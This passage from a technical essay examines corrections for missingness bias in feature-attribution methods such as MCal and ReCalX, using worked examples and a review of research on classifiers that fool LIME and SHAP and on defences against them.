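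The same limit applies to attributions. If revealing patch A gives the same logits as revealing patch B, whatever other patches are visible, the two patches have equal Shapley values. They stay equal after any correction that uses only the logits and the mask level.

### Distortion that depends on the position or shape of the mask

Masks of the same size can distort the outputs by different amounts, as Balasubramanian and Feizi found with scattered and connected black patches. A correction based on the mask level can remove only the average distortion.

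Suppose a brain scan has three patches, and masking each one lowers the margin for "tumor" by the patch's true effect plus an extra amount caused by the black pixels. The extra amounts average 2, so the correction adds 2 to the margin for each masked patch.

| Patch | True effect | Extra drop | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Healthy tissue near the centre | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
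| Border | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The healthy central patch ties with the tumour before and after the correction. The border patch, which has no effect, now counts as evidence against a tumour.

One possible remedy is to include the position of the mask in the correction:

$$\tilde z = Wz+Vm+b$$

Here $m$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks the masked patches, and $V$ holds one number per class and patch. The fit is still a logistic regression, with only 64 extra parameters for four classes and 16 patches. Decker and colleagues' theory already allows a correction to depend on which features are visible, although ReCalX uses only how many are visible.

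This would correct distortions that add up patch by patch. A maze-like pattern comes from the arrangement of the patches, so the correction would also need a measure of shape, such as the number of separate masked regions. If tumours are usually near the centre, $V$ would also partly reflect how much evidence central patches normally contain, and the fit couldn't separate this from the distortion.

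### Features that already match the stand-in

Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, and a collapsed lung can appear as a dark area. If that area is completely black, it scores zero on the original classifier, like the black border of a brain scan, even if its darkness was the reason for the diagnosis. Correcting the outputs cannot reveal the area's importance, because masking it with black leaves the image unchanged.

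A correction can also introduce an error when the nominal mask level overstates how much of the image has changed. Sridhar and colleagues chose which patches to mask regardless of their original values, and some of their brain scans already contained black patches, which masking leaves unchanged. If 8 of a scan's 16 patches are black, a mask that covers 8 random patches changes only 4 on average and can change none. The scan still gets the full correction for a mask level of 1/2. Counting only the patches that change would fix this problem.

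To detect the dark area, the tool needs to mask it with something other than black. It could repeat the explanation with grey or white patches, using a separate correction for each colour, or fill the area with realistic content. The same problem occurs in a table when masked values are replaced with the column mean, because a patient whose blood pressure equals the mean gets a score of zero for it. That score is less of a problem for explaining how the patient differs from the average, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses blood pressure.

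### A correction fitted on a different kind of mask

Decker and colleagues report that patterns of miscalibration can correlate strongly across types of masking. This suggests that a correction fitted on black patches might also help with blurred ones. But correlated errors can still differ greatly in size. The vision transformer's largest calibration error, for example, was about seven times as high with black pixels as with blurring.

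In this invented example, the best temperatures for the two stand-ins are perfectly correlated:

| Masking | Best temperature, black | Best temperature, blur |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Heavy | 4.0 | 1.6 |

If a heavily blurred photograph should have a confidence of 90%, using the temperature for black pixels would reduce it to 71%. MCal can cause the same problem, because an offset that lowers the "maze" logit to compensate for black squares would also lower it for real mazes when the stand-in is a blur.

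The simplest solution is to fit a new correction for each kind of mask, but the correlation could be useful when labelled examples are scarce. Each blur temperature in the table is $1+0.2(T-1)$, where $T$ is the temperature for black, so someone who already had the black temperatures would need to fit only the factor 0.2. Real temperatures won't follow this rule exactly, but a single factor might approximate them reasonably well.

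### Too many classes for the data

Sometimes the logits contain the necessary information, but there are too few examples to learn how to use it. With MCal, this problem is most obvious for a class that never appears among the clean predictions in the fitting data. Lowering that class's offset always reduces the loss, so without a penalty the fit pushes the class's probability toward zero.

With 1,000 equally common classes and 2,000 fitting examples, about 135 classes would have no examples. It would take about 7,000 examples to bring the expected number of missing classes below one. More masked copies of the same photographs don't help, because they add no new classes. During MCal's 5,000 fitting steps, the offset for a missing class could fall by roughly 5, which would divide the odds of that class by about 150.

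Sridhar and colleagues mention a language model's vocabulary as an extreme case. Llama-3.1-8B chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so a full matrix would have about 16 billion entries, twice the model's parameter count. For a multiple-choice question, correcting the scores of the possible answers is enough. For a classifier that needs all its classes, a penalty on the offsets reduces the risk.

### Models that return only a label

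Some services return the predicted class without any scores, a case Sridhar and colleagues leave to future work. One could still make a crude correction by recording, for each mask level and each label, how often the clean prediction was each class. If 30% of the scans labelled "healthy" at some mask level were labelled "tumor" when clean, the correction would return 30% for "tumor" every time it received "healthy" at that level, whether the classifier had been nearly certain or close to undecided.

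If a language model samples its answers from its probabilities, repeating a query gives an estimate of those probabilities. With 100 queries, the standard error for a probability of 50% is 5 percentage points. A LIME explanation based on 5,000 masks would then need 500,000 queries. A surrogate is probably the better choice, since it needs only the labels of clean inputs.

### Classifiers built to deceive

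The hardest case is a classifier whose owner wants the explanation to be wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that make discriminatory predictions on real inputs but follow a harmless rule when an input looks artificial. LIME and SHAP rely mostly on artificial inputs, so their explanations describe the harmless rule.

One of the tests used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. On real records, the classifier predicted high risk for African-American defendants and low risk for everyone else. On artificial records, it used an invented feature uncorrelated with race. The table shows how often this switch removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, for COMPAS and two other datasets.

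| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | gender | 91% | 85% |

When the innocuous rule used two invented features, the success rate against SHAP was only 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues write in their introduction that neither tool flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case, but these results don't support a claim that strong. The classifiers built to deceive SHAP also followed the discriminatory rule on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

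A correction can't expose the discrimination if the classifier recognises every artificial input, because its outputs on those inputs contain no information about race. In COMPAS, 51.4% of the defendants are African-American, so MCal could at best give "high risk" a probability of 51.4% for every masked record. Every feature, including race, would then get the same score. ReCalX would move the outputs towards 50/50, but the invented feature would still be the only one that affects them.

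A poor fit could still warn an auditor. For most classifiers, the outputs on lightly masked inputs should predict the outputs on unmasked inputs fairly well. If they do no better than chance, the explanation can't be trusted, although the values that replace the masked features could also cause this in a classifier that wasn't designed to mislead.

#### Detecting and resisting the deception

The deception works only if the classifier can distinguish artificial inputs from real ones. When Slack and colleagues made it worse at this, both LIME and SHAP again ranked race first. More realistic replacements therefore help. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) review several such methods in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. Neighborhood SHAP draws replacement values from similar records, EMaP changes inputs in ways that better preserve the structure of the data, and CLIME uses constraints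 written by experts. Carmichael and Scheirer note that it is unclear how Neighborhood SHAP otherwise affects the quality of explanations.

Carmichael and Scheirer's method compares the classifier's label for an artificial input with its labels for the most similar real inputs. Frequent disagreement suggests that the classifier treats artificial inputs differently. The auditor needs a set of real records but no logits. In tests on real data, the method detected the deception and exposed the hidden features. Missingness bias might also trigger a detection, because a classifier not designed to deceive, but which predicts "maze" for black-patched dogs, would label similar real photographs differently.

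Using more than one explanation tool also offers some protection. Slack and colleagues found that classifiers built to deceive LIME didn't deceive SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) combines the two tools as a defence.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) evaluates explanations without using artificial inputs. Its method, AXE, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and finds real records with similar values for those features. It then checks whether the classifier's predictions for these records match its prediction for the record being explained. In the COMPAS example, race alone would predict the classifier's output almost perfectly and the invented feature would do little better than chance, so the false explanation would get a low score.

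Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected this kind of deception every time. However, AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the classifier uses that feature. If postcode closely tracked race, an explanation that named postcode could also score well.

A method that works against one kind of deception may fail against others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes theoretical results in which an explanation method can't distinguish a fair classifier from an unfair one. It also cites a proof that detecting such manipulation is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so no known efficient method solves every case.

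### Is missingness bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues argue that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs, whereas earlier work treated it as a deep flaw in how a model represents its inputs. Their reason is that a linear map on the logits removes most of the bias. If such a map makes many more masked predictions match the clean ones, that would be good evidence for the claim, because the masked logits must still have contained the necessary information in a simple form.

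A correction can lower the missingness-bias score even when the masked logits contain no information about the clean prediction. Suppose half of a classifier's clean predictions are "tumor", and masking turns its margin for "tumor" into random noise centred on −5. The classifier then predicts "healthy" for almost every masked scan, which gives a missingness bias of about 0.69. Adding 5 to the margin splits the predictions evenly and reduces the bias to about 0, but the corrected predictions match the clean ones only half the time, which is chance level.

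A better test would compare MCal with a surrogate trained on the same masked inputs and count how often each matches the clean prediction. If they did equally well, the problem would mostly be how the classifier's outputs reflect what it has detected. If the surrogate did much better, the classifier would have lost evidence that was still visible. In the ears example, the gap could reach 18 percentage points.

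MCal's higher accuracy on masked inputs suggests that it recovers at least some real information, but a single corrector usually does worse than retraining, so one linear map doesn't capture all of the distortion. Sridhar and colleagues note that medical images, which they used in their tests, often vary less than ImageNet photographs, and that nobody knows how missingness bias depends jointly on the architecture and the variety of the data. Whether a linear map could repair a network as badly affected as the ResNet-50 on ImageNet is still unknown.

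Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct this way in some types of model, and they suggest trying a small neural network instead of the linear map. This could help when the logits contain the information in a more complicated form, but it would fail on Slack and colleagues' classifiers, whose outputs on artificial inputs don't contain the information.

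## Which model the corrected attributions describe

An explanation tool that queries a corrected classifier explains the corrected classifier. Sridhar and colleagues write that MCal "fundamentally alters" the original, and they expect people to use the corrected version for predictions too, in which case the explanation describes the model in use. If a hospital keeps its original scan classifier for predictions and adds the correction only for explanations, the explanation describes the corrected classifier, but the hospital wants to know why the original reported a tumour.

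To use corrected attributions for that purpose, the hospital needs an argument roughly like this:

1. People who ask for an explanation want to know how the classifier behaves on real inputs.
2. Odd responses to masks are artefacts, because the classifier never receives masked inputs in normal use.
3. The correction removes these artefacts and nothing else.
4. The correction leaves the predictions for clean inputs unchanged.

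Each premise is true only in part.

### Behaviour on real inputs

An experiment by Frye and colleagues gives good support for focusing on real inputs. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for responding to sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people and were equally accurate. When the Shapley calculation filled hidden columns with values from other, randomly chosen rows, sex received a score of zero for the fine-tuned version. When it used values that fitted the visible columns, both versions got similar explanations. An auditor who cares how the network treats real people should prefer the second result, because fine-tuning hardly changed that treatment.

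Some users care about unusual inputs, so the classifier's response to masking is part of the behaviour they are asking about. A loan applicant may ask what would happen if they changed one thing about themselves, which can produce a combination of features that rarely occurs in the data. An engineer may want to know how a classifier performs when a camera loses part of the picture. Hospital records often have gaps, so a classifier that uses them has to handle missing values in practice.

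### Artefacts and learned rules

An odd response to a mask can come from a rule that the classifier also applies to real inputs. For example, a ResNet that labels a photograph of a dog "maze" when black patches cover parts of it may have learned from photographs of mazes to associate a grid of dark squares with mazes. If so, the response reflects how the ResNet recognises mazes, even if it does little to explain how it classifies the original photograph of the dog.

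Both corrections move the masked outputs towards a target, whether or not an artefact caused the gap. The 100 photographs in the surrogate example look the same once masked, and the classifier's average "dog" probability for the complete versions is 58%. If it also outputs 58% for the masked version, there is no artefact to remove. MCal, fitted to these photographs alone, would still change the output to 60%, because 60 of the clean predictions are "dog". If only 52 of the photographs really showed dogs, ReCalX would change it to 52%.

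### Clean predictions

ReCalX changes only the confidence of clean predictions, but MCal can change the predicted class. In the earlier example of 100 masked scans, the fitted correction added 1.25 to the "tumor" logit. MCal's single-corrector version applies the same correction to clean scans, so the prediction for every clean scan with a "tumor" probability between 22% and 50% would switch from "healthy" to "tumor". For those scans, an attribution for "tumor" would explain a prediction that the original classifier did not make.

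Sridhar and colleagues found comparable accuracy on clean inputs, but that doesn't show how many predictions changed. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

One could correct only the outputs for masked inputs. This keeps every prediction on unmasked inputs unchanged, but the tool then compares an original output with corrected ones. Suppose a scan gets 30% for "tumor" both unmasked and with any single patch masked, so every patch has an occlusion score of zero. If correction raises the masked outputs to 60%, every patch scores −0.30. The patches still tie, but they all now look like evidence against a tumor.

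### The classifier's prediction or the true label

The two corrections also pull the outputs towards different targets: the classifier's own clean predictions for MCal, and the true labels for ReCalX.

Suppose a classifier often mistakes harmless cysts for tumors. We mask everything except a suspicious lump in each of 100 scans, and the classifier gives "tumor" a probability of 95% each time. On the complete scans, it predicts "tumor" 90 times, but only 60 of the patients have one. If we fitted each correction to these scans alone, MCal would return 90% and ReCalX 60%. With a corrected baseline of 50%, revealing the lump adds 40 percentage points under MCal and 10 under ReCalX. A radiologist investigating a false alarm needs MCal's figure, because the lump caused the alarm. ReCalX's figure is a better guide to how far a doctor should trust the lump as evidence of a tumor.

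In practice, ReCalX would stay closer to the original than this example suggests, because its temperatures can't single out the cysts.

Covert and colleagues describe the same choice in terms of information. Let $X_S$ be the visible features, $Y$ the true label and $Z$ a class drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities for the complete input. A model that learns to predict the classifier's output from the visible features has a predictive power of at most $I(X_S,Z)$, while the limit for one that learns to predict the label is $I(X_S,Y)$. The two limits are equal if the classifier's probabilities match the true class frequencies for every input.

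With a good classifier, the two targets can be close. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They computed Shapley values by averaging the forest's outputs over real people who matched on the visible answers. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of drugs and measured how much accuracy each drug added, and the two sets of scores agreed. The choice of target therefore matters most when a classifier makes systematic mistakes, and such mistakes are often the reason someone wants an explanation.

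### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have had a related dispute about Shapley values for years. It concerns the values that a tool should give to hidden features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the tool should draw them without regard to the visible features. In their example, two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model simply outputs the first. For an input where both are 1, the Shapley values are:

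| How the tool fills a hidden feature | Feature 1 (used) | Feature 2 (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the visible feature | 0.50 | 0 |
| To match the visible feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, a feature that the model ignores has a nonzero attribution. Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as causes of the program's output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. They find the effect of one input by setting it to a value and letting the others vary as they normally do.

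Frye and colleagues object that a model's formula can be misleading. In this example, a model that outputs the second feature would give the same outputs on every real input, but the scores in the first row would swap. They also point out that mismatched inputs such as (1, 0) lie outside the training data, where a neural network's behaviour is uncontrolled.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, say that the choice depends on the purpose. They tested two cases:

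- **Loans.** They trained a linear model to predict defaults and set each applicant's features to the average, one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. Rankings that ignored correlations lowered the predicted risk much faster.
- **Genes.** They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a model that used only a few genes, rankings that took account of correlations found more of the 40.

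The loan result is true almost by definition, because for a linear model the Shapley value that ignores correlations is exactly the change in log-odds when the feature moves to its average. No other ranking could have done better. The result illustrates what the score means, which an applicant may well want to know. In the gene case, a different model that spread its weights over correlated genes gave a similar benefit and took seconds to fit, whereas calculating Shapley values that account for correlations took six hours. Chen and colleagues conclude that most uses of explanations call for being true to the model.

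Researchers still disagree about whether attributions should account for correlations between features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend ignoring correlations by default for tree-based models on tabular data, and discussing the alternative when columns are closely related. Covert and colleagues prefer to account for correlations when looking for hidden influences, such as bias from a sensitive attribute, but accept that other approaches may suit people who want to know how the model calculates its output.

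#### Where output corrections fit

Someone who wants to be strictly true to the model could reject corrections altogether, because the uncorrected output accurately shows what the classifier does when certain pixels turn black. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view of baselines in general. They fault an attribution that changes with the baseline only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. On this view, missingness bias is part of the classifier's real behavior, though few people would ask how a classifier responds to blackened pixels in an ordinary photograph.

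MCal's goal is closer to Frye and colleagues' position, since it is meant to predict the classifier's output for a real, complete input. But it receives only the logits. If the classifier ignores a feature, revealing that feature leaves the logits unchanged, so a single corrector returns the same output as before and the feature scores zero, as Janzing and colleagues want. For the same reason, MCal would probably give sex a score near zero for the fine-tuned census network and miss the hidden influence.

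A correction that varies with the mask level can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. This score is true neither to the model nor to the data, since it can arise even if the feature is unrelated to all the others.

### Preserving information about the label

Decker and colleagues recognise that an arbitrary correction could distort the behaviour they want to explain. This is the reason for their requirement that a correction preserve information about the true label:

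$$I\big(\mathcal T(f_S(X),S),\,Y\big)=I\big(f_S(X),\,Y\big)$$

Here $\mathcal T$ is the correction, which may depend on the set $S$ of visible features. The condition makes sense for ranking feature sets by predictive power across a dataset, but it is too weak to keep the explanation of a single prediction faithful, because any reversible correction meets it.

Take the toy dog photograph and swap the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" whenever at least one patch is masked. An output of 0.70 for "dog" becomes 0.30, and swapping again restores it, so no information is lost. The clean output stays at 0.90. The Shapley values for "dog" become:

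| | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Swapped on masked inputs | −0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The ranking is now upside down, although the correction kept both the information about the label and the clean prediction.

Decker and colleagues prove that the condition holds for functions that are strictly monotonic in each class's probability. As worded, this includes the swap, which for two classes replaces $p$ with $1-p$, a strictly decreasing function. They must mean strictly increasing functions, because they add that the ranking of the classes doesn't change.

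ReCalX has other safeguards, since a positive temperature can't swap two classes and the fit has to reduce the calibration error. Swapping the classes would raise this error from 0 to 0.83 for a classifier that is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence. But the information condition does little to distinguish ReCalX from MCal. Adding 1.25 to the "tumor" logit is also reversible, so it meets the condition even though it changed the prediction for 75 of the 100 masked scans.

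Keeping the predicted class the same at every mask level is a stronger requirement, but it isn't enough either, because ReCalX meets it and can still change how the features are ranked.

### A classifier that uses dark borders

The hardest case for corrections is when the response to black patches reveals a real fault. Suppose healthy scans in a classifier's training data usually had a wide dark border, while tumour scans filled the frame. The classifier learned to treat dark borders as evidence of health. A hospital now uses it on scans that all fill the frame.

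Suppose a scan is divided into a 4 by 4 grid, with 12 patches on the border and 4 in the centre. One central patch shows a tumour and adds 3 to the classifier's margin for "tumor". Each border patch that turns black lowers that margin by 0.5. If a tool blacks out all 12 border patches, the classifier's shift towards "healthy" looks like missingness bias, but the classifier would respond in the same way to a real scan with a dark border.

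Suppose the hospital fits a correction to its own scans, and the correction adds back the average drop that blackened borders cause. This is $12\times0.5/16=0.375$ for each masked patch. The scores for the margin are:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour patch | 3 | 2.63 |
| Each border patch | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| All 12 border patches together | 6 | 1.50 |
| Each other central patch | 0 | −0.38 |

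The border counts for twice as much as the tumour before the correction and only slightly more than half as much afterwards. A doctor would probably find the new explanation reassuring.

A defender of the correction could reply that the border never varies in this hospital's scans, so it can't explain why patients get different results. The correction would also remove less of the finding if the data were more varied. If half the fitting scans already had dark borders, masking those borders would change nothing, and the average drop would be 0.19 per masked patch. The border's corrected attribution would then total 3.75, against 2.81 for the tumour.

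This is a fair reply as long as the hospital's scans stay the same. If the hospital bought a scanner that leaves a wide dark border, a tumor scan's margin of 2 would drop to −4, and its "tumor" probability would fall from 88% to 2%. The uncorrected attribution contained a warning of this, but the correction removed most of it.

The classifier may have learned a rule that dark borders indicate a healthy scan. This would explain why, in Sridhar and colleagues' tests on brain scans, black patches shifted its predictions towards "healthy" and LIME gave border patches less weight after correction. Ordinary missingness bias could also produce both results. Testing the classifier on unmasked scans with narrow and wide borders would help to distinguish the two explanations. If wider borders make "healthy" more likely among scans with similar tumours, the classifier uses the rule on real inputs.

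### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It includes the model and the output explained, the baseline, how the tool represents absent features, and the known ways in which the method can fail. A corrected explanation should name the corrected classifier as the model explained, and the report should add:

- **Both attributions.** The tool should compute them with the same masks and the same stand-in, so that any difference comes from the correction and not from sampling.
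- **The fitted correction.** For ReCalX, this means the temperature for each range of mask levels. For MCal, it means the matrices and offsets. Readers also need to know the stand-in, the fitting data and whether the target was the true label or the clean prediction.
- **Changed clean predictions.** The report should give their share in a test set, and say whether the explained input is one of them. With ReCalX the share is always zero, so the change in confidence is more informative.

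If the correction changed the prediction for the explained input, the corrected attribution shouldn't be used to explain the original prediction. If the prediction stayed the same but the two attributions disagree about the main features, neither can be assumed correct. The user can make a realistic edit to the disputed feature, or find real inputs that differ mainly in that feature, and check which attribution better predicts the original classifier's response.
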